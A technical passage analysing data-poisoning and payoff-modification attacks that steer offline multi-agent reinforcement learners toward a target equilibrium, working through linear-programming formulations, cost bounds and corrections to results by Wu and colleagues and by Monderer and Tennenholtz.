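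Checking every corner of the box is also out of the question. A game with 5 steps, 10 states and 10 actions per player has 5,000 Q values, so the box has 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ corners. But the margin conditions compare only two entries at a time, which makes it easy to find the worst case. For Row, it is the lowest possible value of the target against the highest possible value of a deviation. For Column, it is the highest possible value of the target against the lowest possible value of a deviation. Writing Q⁻ and Q⁺ for the lower and upper ends of the intervals, the attacker needs

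Q⁻(π†) ≥ Q⁺(a₁, π†₂) + ι for every a₁ ≠ π†₁, and

Q⁺(π†) ≤ Q⁻(π†₁, a₂) − ι for every a₂ ≠ π†₂,

in every state and at every step. Wu and colleagues write that it is enough to move one corner of the box into the unique Nash set. Their own program in effect checks two, which differ in the target's entry.

The attacker computes the ends of the intervals by backward induction. At the last step, they are the average reward minus or plus the radius. At earlier steps, the lower end is

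Q⁻ₕ(s, a) = R̂ₕ(s, a) − ρᴿ + min Σ P(s′) · Q⁻ₕ₊₁(s′, π†),

where the minimum is over all distributions P that the learners consider plausible. The upper end has a plus sign before the radius, a maximum in place of the minimum and Q⁺ in place of Q⁻. The value of each later state is simply the target's own entry there, because the margin conditions also hold in the later stage games.

For example, suppose the target action at step one has an average reward of 0 with a radius of 0.1. It leads to states A and B, each with an observed frequency of 0.5, and the true probabilities may differ from this by up to 0.1. Suppose the target is worth between −0.1 and 0.1 in state A and between 0.3 and 0.5 in state B. In the worst case, A has probability 0.6, so the future value is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. Adding the lowest average reward, −0.1, gives a lower end of −0.04. In the best case, B has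 probability 0.6, so the future value is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. Adding the highest average reward, 0.1, gives an upper end of 0.44.

### Removing the inner optimisation

The minimum over P makes the attacker's problem hard to write as a linear program. The values of later states depend on the poisoned rewards, so the worst distribution can change as the attacker chooses those rewards. If poisoning made B worse than A in the example, the worst distribution would put probability 0.6 on B instead.

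Wu removes the obstacle with linear programming duality, in the appendix of his dissertation. The minimum over P is itself the solution of a small linear program, and its dual is a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. Any feasible solution of the dual gives a number that is no higher than the minimum, so it is a safe lower bound. The dual can be written as follows:

maximise w + Σ (P̂(s′) − ρᴾ) · v(s′) − Σ (P̂(s′) + ρᴾ) · u(s′)

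subject to w + v(s′) − u(s′) ≤ Q⁻ₕ₊₁(s′, π†) for every s′, with u and v at least 0.

Here P̂(s′) is the observed frequency of next state s′, and w is a baseline value for the future. A state's surplus over the baseline, v(s′), is weighted by the lowest probability the state can have, and its shortfall, u(s′), by the highest. In the example, if the baseline is the value of A, −0.1, then state B has a surplus of 0.4. Its probability is at least 0.4, so the bound is −0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.06, the same as the minimum found above. Ignoring the surplus would give −0.1, which is also safe but weaker.

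The attacker can now add w, v and u as variables to the main program and define Q⁻ by this formula. The observed frequencies and the radius are constants, so everything is linear. The dual solution need not be optimal, because a weaker bound only makes the margin conditions harder to meet. It can never make an unsuccessful attack look successful, and it never improves the objective. The upper ends work the same way, with the signs reversed. The corresponding formula for the lower end in Wu's appendix lacks a minus sign. Wu's program lets each probability vary separately by ρᴾ, which includes every distribution within a total distance of ρᴾ, so the program is conservative.

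The resulting program is large but manageable. In the game with 5 steps, 10 states and 10 actions per player, each stage game has 19 joint actions in which at least one player follows the target. The 40 stage games before the last step therefore need 1,520 bounds. Each bound has one constraint for every next state, which makes 15,200 constraints. The program also has 900 margin conditions.

### What the box costs

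Wu and colleagues call the problem with the box and the margin a relaxation of the original one, but the usual term is a restriction, because it allows only some of the attacks that would work. Its solution is always a successful attack if the model of the learners is right, but it may not be the cheapest.

If the plausible set is already a box, the only loss comes from the margin, and that loss disappears as ι goes to 0. This applies to the learner that averages rewards and, in a one-shot game, to the learner with a confidence region.

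For the learner with two payoff tables, an attack that works for every game in the box can cost more than necessary. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors data set contains 100 copies of each of the five records, and c = 1, so every bonus is 0.1. One table subtracts 0.1 from all five averages and the other adds 0.1. The differences between entries are the same in both tables as in the averages, so the attack found above still works, at a cost of 100 × 2.02 = 202. The box also contains games that this learner never considers, in which the target is 0.1 below its average while Row's reward for Paper is 0.1 above. To rule these out, the attacker needs a gap of 0.21 between the averages instead of 0.01. Each of the two changes then grows from 1.01 to 1.21 per record, and the cost rises to 242.

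The waste can build up over several steps. Suppose the target and one of Row's deviations both lead with certainty to the same next state, whose value is uncertain by 0.2 in either direction. In any single game, that value adds the same amount to both entries and cancels out, but in the box it can be low for the target and high for the deviation, so the attacker has to provide an extra gap of 0.4.

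### When an attack exists

The attacker may have too little room if rewards are bounded and the learners are very uncertain. Wu and colleagues give a condition under which an attack always exists. It requires unilateral coverage around the target in every state and at every step, and a reward radius of at most

(b − ι)/(4H)

for every combination. The proof uses the simple attack with rewards of 0, −b and b. Under that attack, the target earns between −ρᴿ and ρᴿ at each step, so with m steps left its value is between −mρᴿ and mρᴿ in every state. Row's deviations are worth at most −b + mρᴿ, and Column's give Row at least b − mρᴿ. In both cases the target wins by at least b − 2mρᴿ. Uncertainty about transitions doesn't matter, because the bounds on the target's future value are the same in every state.

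Since m is at most H, this argument works for any radius up to (b − ι)/(2H), twice what the published condition allows. In a one-shot game where all radii are equal and both players have alternative actions, (b − ι)/2 is also the largest radius at which an attack based on the box can work. This is because the reward for Row's deviation must be at least 2ρᴿ + ι below the target's reward and the reward for Column's at least 2ρᴿ + ι above it, and the two rewards can be at most 2b apart.

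The published condition leads to the following requirements if b = 1, ι = 0.01 and the radius is 1/√N:

| Steps | Largest radius | Records needed per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2475 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.0495 | 409 |
| 10 | 0.02475 | 1,633 |

The number of records needed grows with the square of the horizon. In the game with 5 steps, 10 states and 10 actions, 950 combinations need 409 records each, or 388,550 in total. Collecting them takes at least 77,710 episodes, even if the data are spread evenly and contain nothing else. The weaker condition reduces the requirement to 103 records per combination. Neither condition is necessary for an attack to exist, because the original rewards may already favour the target in many stage games, and some plausible sets are much smaller than their boxes.

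More data make an attack easier to find but raise its total cost. With N copies of the rock-paper-scissors records and a radius of 1/√N, the attack based on the box costs 2.02N + 4√N and exists only when N is at least 5. The cost per copy is 2.42 for 100 copies and 2.06 for 10,000. As N grows and the learners' uncertainty shrinks, the cost per copy approaches 2.02, which is the cost of attacking a learner that simply averages.

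### The matching-pennies experiment

Wu and colleagues' other experiment uses random data from matching pennies, which they also describe as a penalty kick in football. Each player chooses heads or tails. Row's rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when the choices match and between −1 and 0 when they differ. If each reward is replaced by its average, the game's only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. The attacker wants both to choose heads. In the football version, the attacker might want to raise or lower the number of goals.

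The experiment compares the optimal attack with the simple one and with the dominant-strategy attack from the 2023 paper. The costs fit a design with n records of each joint action:

| Average cost | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal attack | 1.06 | 9.09 | 99.47 |
| Simple attack | 2.12 | 16.08 | 250.46 |
| Dominant-strategy attack | 2.06 | 18.31 | 198.38 |

Row gets 0.5 on average when both players choose heads and −0.5 after switching to tails, so Row already prefers the target. Column would switch to tails, which also lowers Row's reward to −0.5. The attacker has to close this gap of 1 and add the margin, so the optimal attack costs slightly more than 1 per record of each joint action. Raising Row's reward for Column's deviation costs the same as lowering Row's reward for the target, as long as Row doesn't start to prefer tails, so there are many optimal attacks.

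The simple attack should cost about 2.5n, where n is the number of records of each joint action, because it lowers the target's reward by 0.5 on average, raises the reward for Column's deviation by 1.5 and lowers the reward for Row's deviation by 0.5. The result for n = 100 agrees with this, but for n = 10 the cost should be about 25, not 16.08. The standard deviation for a single data set of that size is only about 1.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference and the figure is probably a mistake. The ranking of the optimal and simple attacks doesn't depend on it.

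The comparison with the dominant-strategy attack may be misleading. The optimal attack's cost is measured on Row's reward alone, since Column's is always its negative. The 2023 attack changes the two players' rewards separately, and its cost includes both. Measured that way, the optimal attack would cost 2.12, 18.18 and 198.94, almost the same as the dominant-strategy attack. The apparent saving of one half therefore seems to come from including only one player's rewards in the cost. In this game, a dominant-strategy target would need hardly any extra change even if the attacker had to keep the rewards zero-sum. Raising Row's reward for heads against tails from −0.5 to just above 0.5 makes heads better for both players whatever the other does.

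The attack on the Nash equilibrium has a clearer advantage, which is that it needs less data. The rock-paper-scissors data set has no records for four of the nine joint actions, so the dominant-strategy attack cannot work on it. Both experiments use one-shot games with two or three actions per player. They show that the program finds small edits in games of this size, but they give little evidence about how large the edits must be in games with many states and steps.

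### What the attacker must know about the learners

Besides the data, the attacker needs to know that the learners will look for an equilibrium, roughly how they estimate rewards and transitions, and how far their estimates may differ from the averages. Wu and colleagues claim that, with suitable radii, the attack would work on most of the offline algorithms in the literature, whether they estimate the game or estimate Q values directly. They base this on the kinds of estimates these algorithms use. Their experiments compare the costs of attacks and do not test what happens when the attacker misjudges a learner.

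Overestimating the learners' uncertainty is safer than underestimating it. The attack still works because the box contains every game the learners might infer, but its cost is higher than necessary. In the example with 100 copies, attacking a learner that only averages would have a cost of 242 instead of 202. If the assumed radius is much too large, the program may have no solution even though a successful attack exists.

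The attack can fail if the attacker underestimates the learner's uncertainty. Suppose the attacker expects the learner to average the rewards and uses the edits with a margin of 0.01, but the learner actually considers every game with rewards within 0.1 of the averages. It might settle on a game in which (Rock, Rock) gives Row −0.1 and (Paper, Rock) gives 0.09. Row would then prefer Paper to Rock when Column plays Rock, so the target would not be an equilibrium. The learners might still choose the target if they solved a different game, but the attacker could not count on that.

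How the attacker divides a change among the records can also matter, although the program treats all divisions with the same L1 cost as equally good. For example, the attacker might want to raise the average reward in the 100 records of (Rock, Paper), all with reward −1, to 0.01. Setting every reward to 0.01 has an L1 cost of 101. Setting 50 rewards to 1 and one to 0, and leaving 49 at −1, has the same L1 cost. A learner that uses all the records sees the same average in both cases, but some algorithms use different parts of the data for different estimates. After the uneven edit, the rewards are whole numbers that add up to 1, so if the learner splits the records into two halves, the rewards in one half must add up to 0 or less. In that half, Column does at least as well with Paper as with Rock, so the target is no longer a strict equilibrium. The even edit avoids this, but a reward of 0.01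 would look odd in a record of rock-paper-scissors. Wu and colleagues suggest handling such learners by setting the radius to half the width of a confidence interval for the average of a subsample, which would require larger edits.

If a learner takes medians or discards extreme rewards, its estimates are not linear in the rewards, so the attacker cannot put them into this linear program. The success condition still applies, but finding the cheapest attack is a different and possibly much harder optimisation problem.

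## Dominant-strategy targets and the cost of poisoning many players

With more than two players, or with interests that partly coincide, a strict equilibrium can exist alongside others, so the attacker needs another way to leave the learners only one choice. Wu and colleagues (2023) make the target action dominant for every player in every state and at every step, producing what they call a Markov perfect dominant-strategy equilibrium. The method works for any number of players and any mix of interests, but it requires edits to joint actions that can be left alone when the target is a Nash equilibrium, and the number of these joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. The paper contains theorems but no experiments.

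### What the attacker assumes about the learners

Write πᵢ for player i's target action in some state and step, and a₋ᵢ for the actions of all the other players. The target is dominant by a margin ι if

Qᵢ(πᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Qᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + ι for every player i, every aᵢ ≠ πᵢ and every a₋ᵢ,

where the Q values assume that everybody follows the target policy afterwards. A game has at most one such equilibrium.

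The attacker assumes that the learners will play this equilibrium if it exists. Wu and colleagues describe this as the minimal assumption that learners never take dominated actions, and that description is correct for a one-step game.

The assumption is stronger than it sounds when a game has several steps. In the two-step game from the first section, after the attacker has subtracted 6 from every reward in the tripled game, action 1 is dominant for both players at step one, provided that both also choose action 1 at step two. Suppose Column chooses action 2 at step one, and at step two would choose action 2 in the ordinary game but action 1 in the edited one. Row then gets 1 + 1 = 2 by starting with action 1 and 0 + 3 = 3 by starting with action 2, so action 2 is better. Row can rule out this case only by knowing that Column would be playing a dominated action at step two, and Row can't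 learn that from its own rewards.

The difficulty disappears if the attacker gives each player the highest possible reward, b, for the target action and the lowest, −b, for any other action. No player's reward then depends on what the others do, but this is also the most drastic edit available.

### Attacking the players one at a time

The first section used a one-step game to show that an attacker who treats each agent as a lone learner makes unnecessary changes. Here is the game again with the number of records for each joint action:

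| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 3, 3 (10 records) | 1, 2 (90 records) |
| Row plays 2 | 2, 1 (90 records) | 0, 0 (10 records) |

If the target is (1, 1), the joint attack costs nothing. The separate attack has to reverse the order of Row's averages, which are 1.2 for action 1 and 1.8 for action 2. With a margin of 0.1, it must change the difference between them by 0.7. Row used each action 100 times, so the cost is 70 for Row and 140 for both players.

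Wu and colleagues say that any attack of this kind "must be suboptimal", which is too strong. The separate attack is wasteful in their example because the record counts are uneven. With equal counts, Row would average 2 with action 1 and 1 with action 2, and the separate attack would also need no changes to the data.

Uneven counts can also lead the attacker to do too little. If the target is (2, 2), Row's averages already favour action 2, so the separate attack changes nothing, and learners who see the joint actions then play (1, 1). A joint attack with a margin of 0.1 lowers both players' rewards at (1, 1) from 3 to 1.9 and raises them at (2, 2) from 0 to 1.1. Each of these joint actions has only 10 records, so the total cost is 4 × 10 × 1.1 = 44.

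The joint attack depends on what the learners can see. Agents who know only their own actions and rewards would see averages of 1.2 and 1.8, choose action 2, and end up at (2, 2), where they earn nothing. An attacker who wants such agents to play (1, 1) would have to use the separate attack. Wu and colleagues leave this case aside.

### Separating the target from every alternative

To allow for estimation error, the attacker again works with lower and upper bounds on the Q values. In every state and at every step, the attack requires

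Q⁻ᵢ(πᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Q⁺ᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + ι for every player i, every aᵢ ≠ πᵢ and every a₋ᵢ.

The lower bound for the target action must exceed the upper bound for each alternative action, whatever the other players do. The problem is still a linear program, but a larger one. With n players and A actions each, a stage game has n(A − 1)Aⁿ⁻¹ of these constraints (the count in the 2023 paper omits the factor n). Two players with ten actions each have 180 constraints, compared with 18 for a Nash target in a zero-sum game, and ten players with two actions each have 5,120.

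In the appendix to his dissertation, Wu proves that the attack also works on a family of algorithms that raise or lower their estimated Q values by an uncertainty bonus before computing an equilibrium. The bonus has the same effect as slightly changing the reward and transition probabilities. If the attacker's radii are wide enough to include those changes, the learner is solving one of the plausible games, where the target is dominant, so the attacker doesn't need to know whether the learner is optimistic or pessimistic.

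The attack needs full coverage because every joint action appears in at least one constraint. Suppose the target in a one-step game is (1, 1) and the data contain no record of (2, 2). Row must get more at (1, 2) than at (2, 2). The attacker cannot edit a missing record, and a learner might fill the empty cell with the highest possible reward, b. Row's reward at (1, 2) would then have to be above b, which is impossible. If (1, 2) is missing instead, a learner might fill it with −b, and Row's reward at (2, 2) would have to be below −b, which is also impossible.

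An attacker who doesn't know how the learners treat missing data needs full coverage to guarantee that the target is dominant. But against a learner that fills empty cells with 0, like the averaging learner of the last section, the attacker can make the target dominant without full coverage.

### How much data the attack needs

When every combination has some records, the remaining obstacle is uncertainty. Wu and colleagues prove that an attack exists if

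ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1)ρ

for the reward radius ρ of every combination of step, state and joint action. Their proof uses the drastic attack, with a reward of b for each player's target action and −b for the rest. With m steps left, the target is worth at least m(b − ρ) to each player. A deviation is worth at most −b + ρ now and (m − 1)b later. The difference is 2b − (m + 1)ρ, which is smallest at step one, where m = H.

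The deviation's later value is at most (m − 1)b because the learners rule out rewards above b. If they did not, each later reward could be as high as b + ρ, and the condition would become ι ≤ 2b − 2Hρ.

To turn the condition into a number of records, the paper uses the radius

ρ = 2b · √(log(H|S||𝒜|/δ) / N),

where |S| is the number of states, |𝒜| the number of joint actions, δ the allowed probability of error and N the number of visits to the combination. The attack is then possible if every combination has

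N ≥ 4b²(H + 1)² · log(H|S||𝒜|/δ) / (2b − ι)²

visits. Take b = 1, 5 steps, 10 states, 4 joint actions, δ = 0.05 and ι = 0.01. The logarithm of 5 × 10 × 4 / 0.05 = 4,000 is about 8.29, and

4 × 36 × 8.29 / 1.99² ≈ 301.6,

so 302 visits are enough. There are 200 combinations, which makes 60,400 entries, or at least 12,080 episodes of five steps.

The number of visits required per combination rises slowly with the number of players, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. With ten players and two actions each, there are 1,024 joint actions. The formula then requires 504 visits to each of 51,200 combinations, which takes more than 5 million episodes even if the data are spread evenly.

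An attacker who uses the published linear program may need more than 302 visits. Wu leaves the cap on plausible rewards out of that program to keep the notation simple. If the players' actions don't affect the next state and all radii are equal, the program has a solution only if ι ≤ 2b − 2Hρ, which requires 838 visits in this example. Between 302 and 838 visits, an attack exists but the program would not find it.

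Covering algorithms that use bonuses requires even more data. Wu suggests a reward radius proportional to H/√(N + 1) for these algorithms, because their bonuses usually grow with the horizon. If the logarithmic factor stays at 8.29, the condition requires about 1,900 visits per combination, and this number grows roughly with the fourth power of the horizon instead of the square.

The dominant-strategy attack can still tolerate more uncertainty about each combination than a zero-sum attack on a Nash equilibrium. In a one-step game with b = 1 and ι = 0.01, it works up to a radius of 0.995, compared with 0.495 for the zero-sum attack. In the zero-sum game, a single number determines both players' rewards, so the target's value has to be higher than the values of Row's deviations and lower than those of Column's. A dominant-strategy attacker sets each player's rewards separately and can use the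 whole range for both.

### Dominance gaps

Finding the minimum-cost attack on a one-step game splits into small problems, one for each player i and each choice a₋ᵢ of the other players' actions. The constraints in each problem compare the A rewards player i can receive when the others play a₋ᵢ, and no other constraint involves those rewards. The attacker can therefore solve each problem separately and add up the costs.

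Wu and colleagues define the dominance gap as the amount by which the target's reward would have to rise in one such problem:

dᵢ(a₋ᵢ) = max{0, max over aᵢ ≠ πᵢ of [R̂ᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + ρ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] − R̂ᵢ(πᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + ρ(πᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + ι}.

In the example game with target (2, 2) and ρ = ι = 0.1, action 1 is better than action 2 by exactly 1 for each player, whatever the other player does. Each of the four gaps is therefore 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. With N records of every joint action, the attack cost is 5.2N.

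When the counts are equal, raising the target's reward is always one of the methods that need the least total change, because a single increase improves the target relative to every alternative. The cap can limit this increase. If rewards cannot exceed 3, Row's reward for the target action against Column's action 1 can rise only from 2 to 3, so the attacker must also lower the alternative from 3 to 2.7. The total change is still 1.3.

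To allow for the cap, the paper adds an overflow term δᵢ(a₋ᵢ), the total amount by which the alternatives must come down even after the target's reward has reached b. It then claims that the cost lies between N_min and N_max times the sum of all gaps and overflows, where N_min and N_max are the smallest and largest numbers of records for any joint action. The lower bound is wrong as stated. In the example, the gap of 1.3 already includes the overflow of 0.3, so adding them gives 1.6, more than the attack actually costs. What the argument does support is

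N_min · Σ dᵢ(a₋ᵢ) ≤ C\* ≤ N_max · Σ (dᵢ(a₋ᵢ) + δᵢ(a₋ᵢ)),

where C\* is the lowest possible cost.

These bounds can be far apart when the data are uneven. For the table with 10 and 90 records, target (2, 2), no uncertainty and no cap on rewards, the bounds are 44 and 396. The minimum attack cost is 44, because each comparison involves one joint action with only 10 records.

### From one step to several

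With several steps, the attacker could try treating each step as a separate one-step game and adding up the costs. Wu and colleagues show how far this can be from the true cost. Let C\*(h) be the cost of making the target dominant at step h on immediate rewards alone. Then

C\*(H) ≤ C\* ≤ Σ C\*(h) + 2bnH|S|N_max + H²ρ_max|S|nAⁿN_max.

The upper bound comes from an attack that solves each step separately and then raises every player's reward for the full target joint action to b in every state. All future states then have about the same value, so the future no longer affects anyone's choice. Raising these rewards adds the term 2bnH|S|N_max. The last term accounts for the wider margins needed because uncertainty accumulates over the steps.

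The paper concludes that, if the learners are fairly certain about rewards, poisoning the whole game costs only slightly more than poisoning the steps separately. The bound doesn't quite support this when there are few players, since its middle term stays the same however small the uncertainty is. It can even be useless. No feasible attack ever needs to cost more than

N_max · H · |S| · n · Aⁿ · 2b,

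which is the cost of moving every reward in the data from one end of its range to the other. Take two players with two actions, one state, five steps, b = 1 and ρ = ι = 0.1. If each step costs 9.2N on its own, the step-by-step bound comes to 46N + 20N + 20N = 86N, while the universal limit is 80N.

The lower bound counts only the last step because, at earlier steps, future rewards may already favour the target action. Suppose Row's immediate reward favours the wrong action at step one, but the target action leads to a much better state. The target may then already be dominant in the step-one stage game, so the attacker has nothing to change there, even though C\*(1) is positive.

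If the learners consider it plausible that every joint action leads to all states with equal probability, only immediate rewards can make the target dominant, because in that game the current action doesn't affect what happens later. The paper proves that the cost is then at least the full sum Σ C\*(h). The cost is therefore higher when learners know very little about transitions.

### Growth with the number of players

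Wu and colleagues construct a game that is about as hard to poison as possible. Each player gets −b for the target action and b for any other, whatever the others do, and every next state is equally likely. All the dominance gaps equal 2b + 2ρ + ι, and there are nAⁿ⁻¹ of them in each state and step. With at least N records of every combination, any attack must cost at least

N · H · |S| · n · Aⁿ⁻¹ · (2b + 2ρ + ι).

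For one state, one step, two actions per player, b = 1 and ρ = ι = 0.1, each gap is 2.3:

| Players | Cost of the attack | Universal upper bound | Records in the data | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2N | 16N | 4N | 2.30 |
| 3 | 27.6N | 48N | 8N | 3.45 |
| 5 | 184N | 320N | 32N | 5.75 |
| 10 | 11,776N | 20,480N | 1,024N | 11.50 |

With two actions per player and exactly N records of each joint action, the lower bound is the exact cost. With more actions, the bound is slightly too low, because the cap forces the attacker to lower the rewards of every alternative action. The cost per gap is then 2b + (A − 1)(2ρ + ι), or 2.6 for three actions.

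The total cost grows exponentially mainly because the data set does. Each record contains one reward per player, and the average change per recorded reward is 1.15 in every row of the table. With a data set of fixed size, coverage of the joint actions is likely to fail before cost becomes a problem for the attacker. Twenty players with two actions each have 1,048,576 joint actions, so a million records cannot include them all, even in a game with one state and one step.

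As in the hard game, the expected cost is exponential in the number of players when rewards are drawn uniformly and independently between −b and b. Wu shows that it is at least nAⁿ⁻¹ · b/6 with one record of each joint action. The constant seems to be too small by a factor of two. Two such rewards differ by 2b/3 on average, not b/3, and the target is the lower one half the time, so the expected gap is at least b/3. For ten players with two actions and b = 1, the corrected bound is about 1,707N with N records of each joint action, roughly a seventh of the cost in the hard game.

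### What stronger assumptions would save

Wu and colleagues call the exponential cost the price of flexibility, since an attacker who knows more about the learners could aim for a weaker kind of equilibrium. The coordination game from the second section illustrates the saving. It gives each player a reward of 2 at (1, 1), 1 at (2, 2) and 0 otherwise, and the attacker wants (2, 2). To make action 2 dominant for both players by a margin of 0.1, the attacker raises Row's reward at (2, 1) and Column's at (1, 2) from 0 to 2.1, which costs 4.2 if the dataset has one record of each joint action. Raising only Row's reward costs half as much and still makes (2, 2) the only equilibrium.

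The same idea works with more players. The attacker orders the players and makes the target action dominant for player 1. Player 2's target action then needs to be best only when player 1 follows the target, player 3's only when players 1 and 2 do, and so on. In the hard game with ten players, this reduces the number of gaps from 5,120 to 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 and the cost from 11,776N to about 2,353N. The cost still roughly doubles with each additional player, and the attack still needs full coverage because player 1's comparisons involve every joint action. The learners also have to reason about one another, which they can't do from their own rewards alone.

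Making the target merely a strict equilibrium would greatly reduce the attack cost. In the hard game, it requires only one comparison per player, ten in all, for an attack cost of 23N. But everyone choosing the other action would remain a strict equilibrium, with each player's payoff still b after the attack, so the learners would have no particular reason to move to the target.

Wu expects a Nash target to need smaller changes and less data than a dominant one. The 2024 attack by Wu and colleagues covers only two-player zero-sum games, so it does not show how little an attacker would need to change to create a unique Nash equilibrium among many players. A strictly dominant target also rules out every other coarse correlated equilibrium, because a player who sometimes chose another action would gain by always playing the dominant one.

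The cost is also high because it counts every record the attacker edits. Wu compares the attack with work by Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in which an outside party makes the desired behaviour dominant by promising payments, but pays only for the joint action the players choose.

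## Changing the payoffs directly: mixed equilibria, chosen values and discrete rewards

A data poisoner changes what the learners believe about the game, but not the game itself. An outsider who controls the payoffs has an easier task, because the players receive the new payoffs exactly and the target only has to be an equilibrium of one game, not of a whole set of plausible games. Wu and colleagues study this problem, which they call game modification, in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*. The outsider may be a well-meaning designer or an adversary. With exact payoffs, the target can also be a mixed equilibrium, which poisoned data usually cannot guarantee.

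### Promising payments

The oldest version of the idea involves no deception. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first presented in 2003) considers an outsider who cannot change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone, but can promise non-negative payments that depend on the joint action. The players trust these promises. As in the dominant-strategy attack, the only assumption about the players is that they avoid dominated actions.

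Their example has two agents who each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent who has the fast one alone gets 6 and an agent who has the slow one alone gets 4, but sharing a provider halves the payoff:

| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 uses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The outsider wants the two agents to use different providers. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one. If agent 2 uses the fast provider, agent 1 now gets 13 by also using it and 4 by using the slow one. If agent 2 uses the slow provider, agent 1 gets 6 from the fast one and 2 from the slow one. Fast is therefore dominant for agent 1, and slow is dominant for agent 2 by similar reasoning. The agents end up on different providers, so the outsider pays nothing.

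The "k" in the title is the most that the outsider might actually have to pay. For a single target joint action, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible k is the sum, over the players, of the most each could gain by deviating alone from the target in the original game. It is therefore zero for any pure Nash equilibrium. In the coordination game with payoffs of 2 at (1, 1) and 1 at (2, 2), the outsider can get (2, 2) without paying anything by promising each player 2.1 for choosing action 2 when the other chooses action 1. The same two changes cost the data poisoner of the last section 4.2.

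When the target is not an equilibrium, the outsider has to pay each time the game is played. In the one-step game from the first section, each player gains 1 by leaving (2, 2), so the outsider must pay a total of 2 per play to keep them there. A data poisoner with one record of each joint action and a margin of 0.1 changes the recorded rewards by a total of 4.4, but only once. The outsider's payment also gives a weaker result, because each player is indifferent about leaving (2, 2) while the other stays. Monderer and Tennenholtz's definition of dominance allows such ties as long as the action is strictly better in at least one case.

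If the outsider would accept any joint action from a larger set, finding the cheapest promise is NP-hard. *Game Implementation* (2022) conjectures that the problem also belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, but notes that nobody has published a proof.

The outsider can also target a mixed equilibrium. In the provider game, the outsider may consider payoffs of 6 and 4 unfair and prefer the mixed equilibrium, in which each agent uses the fast provider with probability 4/5 and expects 3.6. This is fairer, but both agents are worse off than under either pure equilibrium. Implementing a mixed equilibrium costs the outsider nothing if the outsider can see the probabilities, as an administrator can by inspecting the programs the agents submit. An outsider who sees only the chosen actions cannot tell a probability of 4/5 from a probability of 1. Monderer and Tennenholtz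 therefore add a device that correlates the agents' choices, which lets such an outsider implement every mixed or correlated equilibrium at no cost.

### Exact probabilities need exact payoffs

A data poisoner who wants a mixed equilibrium runs into a different difficulty. Take the zero-sum game with these payoffs to Row:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
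| Row plays 2 | −0.5 | 1 |

In the game's only equilibrium, both players choose action 1 with probability 2/3, and the value is 0. Raising the payoff at (1, 1) from 0.25 to 0.26 changes this probability to 1.5/2.26, or about 0.664. The equilibrium is still unique and mixed, but it is no longer the target.

The reason is that a player who mixes must be indifferent between the actions in the mix, so their expected payoffs must be exactly equal. Let a, b, c and d be the four payoffs, reading the table row by row. Row is indifferent against the target mix only if 2(a − c) = d − b, and Column only if 2(a − b) = d − c. The games that satisfy both equations form a flat two-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional space of payoffs, so they have no volume. A plausible set that allows even a little error in each reward has volume, so it cannot fit inside that surface. A pure target requires only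 strict inequalities, which leave room for error. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason their work on modification can handle mixed targets but their work on data poisoning cannot.

There are exceptions, since some plausible sets have no volume. A learner that averages the recorded rewards considers only one game, and a poisoner can give that game any payoffs. A borderline case is the cautious learner with two payoff tables, one below the averages and one above. If every joint action has 100 records and the bonus is 0.1, the two tables differ only by a constant, and both still have the target as their equilibrium. But suppose (1, 1) has 100 records and the other joint actions have 400 each, which reduces their bonus to 0.05. Row, who uses the lower table, then plays action 1 with probability 0.682, and Column, who uses the upper one, plays it with probability 0.652. The attacker can bring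 both probabilities back to 2/3, for example by raising the average at (2, 1) to about −0.433 and lowering the one at (2, 2) to about 0.967. But no edit to the rewards can make the target an equilibrium of both tables, as the success condition for data poisoning requires. Both tables can satisfy the two equations only if the bonuses also satisfy them, and the bonuses depend on the record counts, not the rewards.

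An attacker who accepts roughly the right probabilities is better off, but loses the guarantee of an exact policy. If each payoff in the example may be off by up to 0.01, Row's probability of action 1 stays between 0.658 and 0.676.

### When a mixed equilibrium is the only one

Someone who sets the payoffs exactly must still ensure that the chosen equilibrium is the only one. Wu and colleagues show that a pair of strategies (p, q) is the only equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game if and only if it meets two conditions. A player's support is the set of actions that player uses with positive probability.

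The first condition is that, against q, every action in Row's support earns Row exactly the value v, and every other action earns strictly less. Against p, every action in Column's support must give Row exactly v, and every other action must give Row strictly more. In the example, both players use both actions. Against the target mix, Row gets 0.25 × 2/3 − 0.5 × 1/3 = 0 from action 1 and −0.5 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 0 from action 2. The same calculation applies to Column.

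The second condition is that the indifference equations have only one solution. For Column's probabilities y₁ and y₂ and the value v, the equations in the example are

0.25y₁ − 0.5y₂ − v = 0

−0.5y₁ + y₂ − v = 0

y₁ + y₂ = 1.

They have exactly one solution because the matrix of their coefficients,

| y₁ | y₂ | v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

is invertible; its determinant is 2.25. This is the payoff matrix, restricted to the two supports, with an extra row and column. The payoff matrix alone would be the wrong thing to test. Its determinant here is 0.25 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, although the equilibrium is unique.

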